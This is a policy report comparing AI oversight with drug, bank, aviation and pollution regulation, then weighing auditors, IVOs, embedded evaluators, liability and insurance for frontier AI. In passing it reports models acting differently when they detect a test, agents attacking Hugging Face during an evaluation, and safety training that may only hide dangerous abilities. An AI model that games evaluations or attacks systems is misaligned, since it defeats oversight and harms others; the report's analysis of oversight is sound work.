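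The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the following year a large trial suggested a risk of heart attacks. The agency had no legal power to order the manufacturer, Merck, to change the label, so the two sides negotiated over the wording until April 2002. More reviewers would not have solved the problem in 2001, because the agency already knew about the risk. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes, along with more fee money for monitoring.

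### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have unusually good access to the companies they oversee. They can read internal documents, question managers and order changes, mostly in confidence. The Federal Reserve had all of these powers over Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, and found many of the bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets had tripled in two years, from $71 billion to $211 billion. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. The simple leverage ratio did well in Haldane and Madouros's tests on large banks, but it did not reflect the danger here. It stood at about 8% because it ignored the losses on bonds that the bank planned to keep.

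The Federal Reserve's own 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, describes how slowly supervisors acted on Silicon Valley Bank. In November 2021 they raised six problems with the bank's preparations for a rush of withdrawals, yet continued to rate it satisfactory in that area. In August 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began drafting a formal agreement to require improvements, which was still unfinished when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

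The bank was also able to avoid fixing the problem by changing its computer model. It had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which brought the figures back within the limit without reducing the risk. An AI developer could do something similar by redefining a dangerous capability after its model has reached the threshold.

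Barr gives several reasons for the delay in his review. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also loosened the rules for banks of this size. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required this. Randal Quarles, who led supervision for much of that period, disputed that he had weakened it. Barr reviewed his own institution in under two months, so he may have been too kind to the people then in charge, but his central finding is more believable because it embarrasses them.

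### An experiment with pollution inspectors

None of these inquiries can show what would have happened if the agency had carried out more inspections. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of more inspections in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories were breaking strict pollution limits.

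The researchers randomly chose about half of a sample of 960 factories for extra inspections, roughly doubling how often inspectors visited. The regulator could not choose which factories received the extra visits, but it still chose the targets of its ordinary inspections.

Inspectors made the additional visits as planned and sent more notices about violations, but factories' compliance improved only slightly. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity, for extreme polluters, and the random visits found few of them.

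When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they used signs such as past readings and complaints to guess which were the dirtiest. About half of the factories got less than one visit a year, while those that looked worst might get ten. The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment's results, so it is less certain than the direct finding that extra random visits did little.

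This is awkward for people who want to protect weak agencies from error or corruption by taking away their discretion. Gujarat's inspectors were short of resources and had poor information about pollution, yet their judgement was still worth having. The researchers also estimated that better monitoring would cut emissions further. (A separate experiment by some of the same researchers dealt with the private auditors that factories hired.)

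For AI, choosing which companies to inspect matters most when there are thousands of them, as with hiring software. New York City probably chose the wrong employers to review, since those it chose had already published an audit. A regulator can examine every frontier developer, but its staff still have to choose which models and dangers to test.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Boeing 737 MAX offers the closest parallel to a frontier AI model. Boeing had it certified as a new version of an aircraft from 1967, so the rules required fresh checks only on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects. Similarly, a developer might test a model, then give it internet access and permission to run its own code. Each addition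 might be fairly safe alone, but together they could let the model attack other computers.

Aviation has settled engineering standards, which AI lacks. Under the usual standard, a failure that would destroy an airliner must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If that one failure can bring down the aircraft, the design misses the standard by a factor of 10,000. If two independent sensors have to fail in the same hour, the rate is

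1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

and the design passes. Boeing could rely on one sensor for MCAS because it assumed that pilots would correct a failure in time, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic. The arithmetic was fine, but the assumption about pilots was wrong. AI evaluators have to make similar assumptions about people, and they have no equivalent of the sensor's failure rate to start from.

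Regulators of older technologies can also check their judgement against decades of accident records. Over the five years before the inquiry, the world's airlines had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so a new aircraft that does much worse stands out. AI regulators are only starting to collect reports of serious incidents, and they seldom know how many times people used a system without trouble. However, the House Transportation Committee thought that the American aviation safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

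Time is another difference. Boeing applied to the FAA to certify the MAX in June 2012 and received approval in March 2017. A developer that released three important models a year would release 14 in that time. If an AI regulator took as long to approve each model, almost nobody would still be using it by the time it was approved.

An approved medicine also stays the same from year to year, because its maker needs permission for any important change. AI developers adjust their models after release, and their customers connect them to new tools and data. A regulator that tests a model once therefore learns less than a drug reviewer does about what people will be using next year. An AI regulator would have to follow changes continuously, much as resident inspectors do at a nuclear plant. Placing two inspectors at each of ten developers would take 20 people, equal to about half of the AI Office's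 present safety unit.

Fees would be easier to copy. A regulator with 160 specialists, at an assumed cost of €150,000 each, would need €24 million a year, or €2.4 million from each of ten developers. That is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. But an agency funded by ten developers would depend heavily on each of them, so the law would have to set the fees in a way that prevents any single company from threatening to withhold payment.

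AI regulators also have some advantages. They can run the same test on an exact copy of a model thousands of times, without building a prototype or putting a patient at risk. They can repeat a developer's own experiment in days if they have access to the model and enough computing power. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, a problem crash investigators do not have when they test a wing.

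Stopping a dangerous AI model may be easier or harder than grounding an aircraft, depending on how the model was released. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and airlines had to park hundreds of aircraft. A company that runs its model on its own servers could switch it off within minutes of a government order. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, the order would come too late to remove the copies people already have.

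## Can independent auditors and verifiers make up for weak agencies?

Boeing's designees worked for the company whose aircraft they were checking. Many proposals for AI would use outside bodies instead, so that a government short of specialists could rely on private ones. A private auditor can pay market salaries and hire people of any nationality, which the EU's AI Office cannot. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the government still needs someone who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

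### Four designs

In an ordinary third-party audit, a company hires an outside body to check its conduct against a standard and write a report. New York City's bias audits of hiring software work this way.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulator would write the detailed rules and monitor its clients. The government would check whether those clients were achieving the outcome, and could revoke the regulator's licence if they weren't. Competition for clients should lead regulators to find cheaper and better methods, while the threat of losing their licence should stop them from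 attracting clients by being lenient.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the government approves to assess AI systems. As in a regulatory market, the government licenses these bodies, but it does not have to set an outcome or require anyone to use them.

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can watch tests as they happen. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. (Both companies also signed a White House accord that month that provides for an external auditor.)

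| Design | Who sets the standard | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Who gets the findings | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, as in Illinois | The developer, in its own safety plan | The developer | Unredacted documents | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | The attorney general can sue |
| Regulatory market | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the rules | The AI company, from a licensed list | Whatever the private regulator's rules require | The private regulator, which the government oversees | Penalties for the company; loss of licence for the regulator |
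| IVO, as in California | The IVO proposes its methods; the state approves the IVO | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | No automatic penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer and evaluator agree on it | The developer, unless someone else funds the work | Work in progress, as far as the developer allows | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty for breaking the pledge alone |

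### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as otherwise similar to California's and New York's. The act uses California's thresholds for compute and revenue. From January 2028, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.

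Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's main job is to check whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety plans. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the plan is strict enough, so a developer could get a good report by following a weak plan.

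The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder to reconstruct later how the auditor reached a conclusion. The act doesn't mention access to the models themselves or interviews with staff, so a developer could argue that a compliance audit needs neither.

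State officials will see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. The attorney general could probably get more through a lawsuit, but must use the redacted version to decide whether to sue.

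Under the act's independence rules, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer can replace an auditor it finds too strict, and no official has to approve the auditor beforehand. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that writes a careless report, though other laws might apply.

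Illinois will at least have large developers share the cost of administration through fees. A federal law may also replace parts of the scheme, since Illinois will let developers comply with designated federal rules instead if those rules include equivalent audits. No such rules exist yet, but a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would create them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the draft would have CAISI license IVOs and require large developers to retain one twice a year. The IVO would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would judge whether the developer's safety plan was adequate. CAISI would receive the results and could refer cases for prosecution. This design is much stronger than Illinois's, but CAISI would have to supervise the auditors as well as do its own testing. Virginia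 is moving more cautiously and has ordered officials to study whether IVOs would work (DLA Piper, 2026).

### California regulates the auditors first

California has made rules for auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire any. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, but legislators removed the requirement, as they did with several other AI bills. Trade associations opposing AB 1405, a separate bill to regulate auditors, called the current AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive audit standards and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. The associations had an interest in avoiding audits, but the Assembly committee accepted that the lack of a framework was probably the main obstacle.

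On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills meant to supply that framework. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets each applicant propose its own tests, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates that don't depend on the result.

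SB 813 is voluntary and expressly allows developers to build or release a model without an IVO's approval. An approved IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any particular company. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. That description is fair for the approval scheme, but Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier.

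#### Does SB 813 protect companies from lawsuits?

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour if someone sued them for harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Critics of such schemes worry that companies would look for a certificate that is easy to get and then use it to defend themselves in court.

The signed law contains no immunity and no presumption, so it offers companies much less than the original bill did. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer can therefore use its audit as evidence before a jury, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor or that the company ignored its findings. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by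 itself make a company liable.

#### The auditors' register

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of AI controls needed for compliance with state law. Under the conditions described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who, as the client's employee, had a material role in the audited work in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after an audit, but the final law does not.

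Registration is mostly paperwork. An auditor submits its business details, a description of up to 500 words and an account of the standards it follows. The law requires auditors to be competent, but doesn't make them pass a test before they register. The agency may adopt further professional standards and investigate complaints. It can remove an auditor after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and their licensing board handles complaints against them.

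This complaints system could fail the way New York City's did. The auditor sends its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require it to send a copy to the officials who run the register. So the people best placed to notice a bad audit are the auditor's employees, whom the law protects if they report it, and the company that paid for the audit. Someone harmed by the AI system might never see the report.

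The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The final law may cost less to run, but this calculation suggests that a small profession can't easily pay for its own supervision.

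### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

It is hard to measure how much a client's money distorts an audit, because that requires knowing what an honest audit would have found. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this distortion in Gujarat, where they also ran their experiment with pollution inspectors.

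In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were stricter on paper than those in Illinois's act. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and a certificate renewable every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm had to give up a client after three years. A firm could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

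Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's longer report for one of its funders, says a proper audit cost about 20,000 to 40,000 rupees to carry out, with textile factories, which made up most of the sample, at the top of that range. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

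The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not choose or dismiss one;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough for honest work and a small profit;
- independent technical staff made unannounced visits to repeat the readings after a random 20% of the auditors' visits (these were the "back-checks");
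- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the researchers ran back-checks on a sample of these factories too, to compare the auditors' reports with the truth.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For soot and dust from chimneys, auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the factories that did not pay them, so picking more honest people does not fully explain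 the improvement.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. In the preliminary analysis, doubling the number of government inspections had an estimated effect about half that size, which was not statistically significant, so better private audits apparently reduced pollution more than the extra inspections did.

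The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests paying for accuracy helped. About 30% of factories in both groups submitted no audit, and many of them went unpunished. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

#### Copying the experiment for AI

A government could copy the central fund fairly easily by charging developers a fee and paying the auditors itself. Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement in June 2026, with government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

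Back-checks would need more adaptation. A Gujarat audit team with a full load of 15 factories made 45 visits a year. If each visit had a 20% chance of being checked, the team's chance of escaping a check all year was 0.8⁴⁵, or about 1 in 23,000. At the same rate, an auditor that wrote one report a year, on one frontier developer, would escape a check 80% of the time, so a government would have to check part of every report instead of sampling a few. It would also need a correct answer to compare each report with. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

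The experiment also depended on factories fearing the regulator. The worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties, cut pollution the most once auditors reported honestly. If the agency had never acted on accurate reports, factories would have had little reason to change.

### When private checking failed

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose which agency would rate the securities and paid its fee. The ratings also had legal force, because regulators let banks hold less capital against securities with high ratings. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 the agency Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

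Poor models and the fall in house prices were partly to blame, but there is evidence that commercial pressure mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency, where the team monitoring existing securities made more accurate judgements than the team handling new business. The size of this gap predicted later downgrades.

American officials had little power to correct these problems. In 2006, Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, supervise credit rating agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings. After the financial crisis, the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law only required a study of the idea, and issuers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

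The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows that a private certifier can miss a fraud even when nothing suggests it was trying to please its client. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone its certificate covered. More than 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. European law lets private "notified bodies" certify medical devices, and PIP hired a German one, TÜV Rheinland. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice every time. It never had the implants examined or inspected PIP's business records, although purchase records might have revealed the wrong silicone.

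French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. TÜV has said PIP deceived it too. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices and records, but had to act if it had evidence of a problem. Women who sued TÜV therefore had to argue that it should have noticed a problem. Illinois's auditors may face the same difficulty, since a review of the developer's documents can miss anything the developer leaves out.

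After PIP, the EU required surprise inspections and examined its notified bodies more closely. Many gave up the work or lost their authority. Stricter rules for devices then gave the remaining bodies more work. By 2023 the shortage of notified bodies was bad enough that the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. A government that screens AI auditors carefully should expect a similar shortage, since it would be starting with far fewer of them.

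### Who can audit a frontier developer?

The most detailed recent proposal for such audits comes from AVERI, a non-profit institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a check of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and they say this level still needs technical research.

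These levels would help officials distinguish between audit reports that might otherwise look alike. A clean report after three weeks with documents the company selected means much less than one after a year with free access to its servers. But the levels don't define how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor could be very confident about how a company works and still have no standard for passing or failing it.

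Auditors' access to the model matters, as does their access to documents. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send questions to a model and read its answers will miss a lot. An auditor with access to the model's internal parameters can retrain a copy to check whether safety training has only hidden dangerous abilities, and can use the company's records to find out what its staff had already seen. Access to the parameters would also let a dishonest auditor steal the model. Developers therefore have a real reason to limit that access, though they can also use the risk as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

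Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is fairly generous on access. It would give evaluators the company's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would publish a review saying whether they disagreed with the company's main conclusions and whether its redactions were justified. The company should generally restrict what they publish only to protect confidential information. These would also be sensible terms for embedded evaluators. Without the right to publish, an evaluator who finds something alarming can only tell the company, which may already know.

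Embedded evaluators could notice problems that an annual audit would miss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days during a test, and somebody watching the tests would have had a better chance of stopping them than an auditor who arrived months later. But evaluators who work every day with a developer's staff may come to share their views. Duflo and colleagues point to psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The American nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors for this reason, and pays them itself. Anthropic and OpenAI can end a voluntary arrangement, so their evaluators have less protection than a government inspector.

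There are also very few suitable auditors. The British government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, of which 84 specialised in it. Most of this work concerns bias, data protection, management systems and similar areas, which need different skills from testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. METR, which does test frontier models, has only 30 staff. It doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Donations can support a small group like this, but may not cover annual audits of the whole industry.

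The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, and it would struggle to replace that client because there may be only ten possible customers in the world. Assigning auditors at random would stop a developer from dismissing its auditor, but if only three or four auditors are qualified, strict rules on conflicts of interest might leave only one to assign.

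### What government would still have to know

The main objection to all these designs is that a government too weak to check AI companies may also be too weak to check their auditors. The designs differ in what officials would still have to find out.

| Design | What officials would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Ordinary audit | Which developers the law covers; whether the auditor had the skill and access to find a breach; whether a reported breach is serious enough to take to court |
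| Regulatory market | How much risk to accept; how to measure it before a disaster; whether a private regulator's clients are safe or have only been lucky |
| IVO | Whether the methods it proposes can detect the danger; when new models make those methods obsolete; whether its sources of income affect its judgement |
| Embedded evaluators | What the developer kept from them; whether they have grown too close to its staff; whom to believe when the company disputes a warning |

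A regulatory market could reduce agencies' work the most, because officials would only have to measure the outcomes private regulators achieve. This could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that any one developer causes a catastrophe. With ten developers, it should expect one catastrophe in 100 years. If lenient private regulators let the risk rise tenfold, ten years would still pass on average before the first one. Officials couldn't wait for that evidence, so they would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead, which takes much the same expertise as judging the developers.

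Governments can also pay private regulators in ways that weaken oversight. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this mathematically in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to the checks and regulators would have little reason to invent better ones. They recommend paying regulators steadily, except when the government discovers that a regulator missed something it should have caught. The model is simplified, but the recommendation is plausible. It also requires a government that can discover what private regulators missed.

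California's SB 813 originally created a seven-member commission to set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise for every industry that uses AI. The final law dropped the commission and its power to write standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will consult working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups bring in more knowledge, but officials still have to decide which verifiers to approve when the engineers and safety experts disagree.

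Financial auditing gives some idea of what it costs to supervise auditors properly. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. Its 2024 budget was about $385 million. In that year's inspections, 39% of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had signed off without enough evidence. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, these deficiencies occurred even though the auditors have had detailed standards for decades and risk losing the right to practise. The board oversees thousands of audits, so an AI equivalent would be far smaller, but it would need to do the same kind of work.

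Relying on auditors can still save a government a lot of staff. In the earlier example of an agency with 120 assessments a year, testing everything itself took 20 weeks of one person's work per assessment, or 55 specialists. Suppose private auditors do this testing, and the agency reads every report (one week each) and repeats a fifth of the tests, spread across all the developers:

(120 × 1 + 24 × 20) ÷ 44 = 13.6,

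so it would need about 14 specialists. That is well within the size of the AI Office's present safety unit. They would have to be as skilled as the auditors, however, because someone who can't run the test can't check whether another person ran it properly. An agency with no such people gains nothing from the arithmetic.

Testing by private auditors would still require the equivalent of 55 specialists, and the auditors would recruit from the same small group as the agencies and the developers. They can pay more than the AI Office does, which should bring some people back from the developers, but they may also hire away some of the Office's own staff.

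Private auditors help least when an agency knows enough but is unwilling to act. BIS had itself inspected Megaspeed but did not blacklist it until the press took up the story. Another report sent only to BIS might have changed nothing, but a public one could have pushed it to act. How much pressure Illinois's audits put on the attorney general will depend on how much developers redact. If a developer removes the details of a breach as a trade secret, journalists may be unable to tell whether the attorney general has ignored a serious violation or a trivial one.

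## What can liability, insurance, whistleblowers and voluntary commitments do?

An audit does little good if the official who receives it will not act. People harmed by an AI system can sue without that official's help, and insurers, employees and AI companies can also act before a regulator does. But someone in government still has to decide the lawsuit, read the employee's tip or check whether the company kept its promise.

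### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law makes whoever wrongfully causes harm compensate the victim, which gives companies a reason to prevent harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four tests. The table applies these tests to two kinds of AI harm.

| Shavell's test | A chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice | A model helps to cause a catastrophe |
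|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer, which favours liability | The developer, though perhaps nobody knows enough |
| Could the company pay for the harm? | Yes, which favours liability | Probably not, which favours regulation |
| Would anyone sue? | Probably, if the patient kept the conversation | Perhaps not, if nobody can trace the harm to one model |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability, because courts hear only disputes over actual harm | Liability, but the saving is tiny compared with the harm |

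Liability can be much cheaper to run than regulation for ordinary products. If one risky product in 50 hurts someone, a regulator has to examine all 50, while a court may only have to examine that one.

The ability to pay matters most for large disasters. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), society wants each company to choose the spending on precautions, x, that minimises

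x + p(x) × h,

where p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending and h is the harm it would do. A company that worries only about lawsuits instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of h and y, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of an accident that does $10 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth 1% × $10 billion = $100 million to society. A company with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would save it only 1% × $1 billion = $10 million, or $5 million if victims had an even chance of suing. If the safeguard costs $30 million, the company would lose money by buying it even though society would benefit. A regulator could require the safeguard in advance and enforce the requirement with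 a fine small enough for the company to pay.

The largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay for a $10 billion accident, but a much larger disaster could exceed what they can pay. Small developers can't cover as much damage, and one that publishes a model for anyone to download might have almost nothing for victims to collect.

Shavell finds that using regulation and liability together is usually best. A regulator that can't tell how risky each company is has to set one standard for all of them. If companies also face lawsuits, the regulator can set that standard lower, because the riskiest companies will do more than it requires. Liability adds nothing in the model when companies could pay for only a small part of the harm or would rarely face a lawsuit, so it won't always help a weak agency. Shavell also assumes that companies obey the standard, an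 assumption that people who doubt government capacity dispute.

#### AI liability law in 2026

Most American claims over AI harm still rely on ordinary state law, under which the victim usually has to prove that the company was careless or the product defective. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

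In the best-known American case so far, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. Settlements compensate families sooner than a trial would, but they leave other developers without a ruling on what the law requires.

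The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. These powers reduce companies' information advantage without a specialist agency. The directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, but does not compensate someone who loses a job offer because of biased software.

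### Damages for a near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts charge the company punitive damages, a payment beyond compensation, for the disaster its conduct could have caused.

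Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $20 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so it takes only $20 million of that into account. Suppose the same model has a 10% chance of causing a small accident. To make the developer consider the other $480 million, a court would have to award

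$480 million ÷ 10% = $4.8 billion

after the small accident, on top of compensation. A developer that expected such an award would have a reason to reduce the risk of the larger disaster before release.

The scheme is harder to use when near misses are rare. If the chance of a near miss were 2%, the award would have to be $24 billion, more than the developer is worth. Weil concedes that his framework wouldn't work very well if AI company leaders expected few near misses.

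Another objection is that companies might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. For example, a developer could stop its model from sending abusive emails without making it any less able to attack a power grid. Weil acknowledges this risk in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He argues that damages should depend heavily on how much preventing a particular small harm also reduces the associated catastrophic risk.

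That answer would be hard for a court to apply, because a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and how much a given precaution would have reduced it. Regulators struggle with the same questions, and a court has to rely on experts hired by the two sides. But a court has an actual accident to study, and it can compel the company to hand over documents.

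Weil's scheme would also require changes to American law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that victims currently have to prove negligence, and that courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil wants strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema, he compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, which already carries strict liability. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a developer took enough care, which is one of the hardest questions in an ordinary AI case, but they would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm.

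Weil writes that most of the objections he hears to his liability proposals come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would pass the proposals. But Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who take the danger seriously, think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI developers directly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, because it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they impose on others. For catastrophes, the case for direct regulation seems stronger, since Weil's scheme depends on a smaller accident happening first, which it may never do.

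### What insurers can and cannot do

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to find out how likely it is. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers influence their customers, including pricing by risk, choosing whom to cover, writing conditions into contracts and advising on how to prevent losses.

Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover and its insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of having to pay all of it. Expected claims are $20 million a year, so the annual premium has to be at least that much. If the developer adopts a safeguard that halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by about $10 million. The insurer could also refuse to pay for harm from any model released without outside testing.

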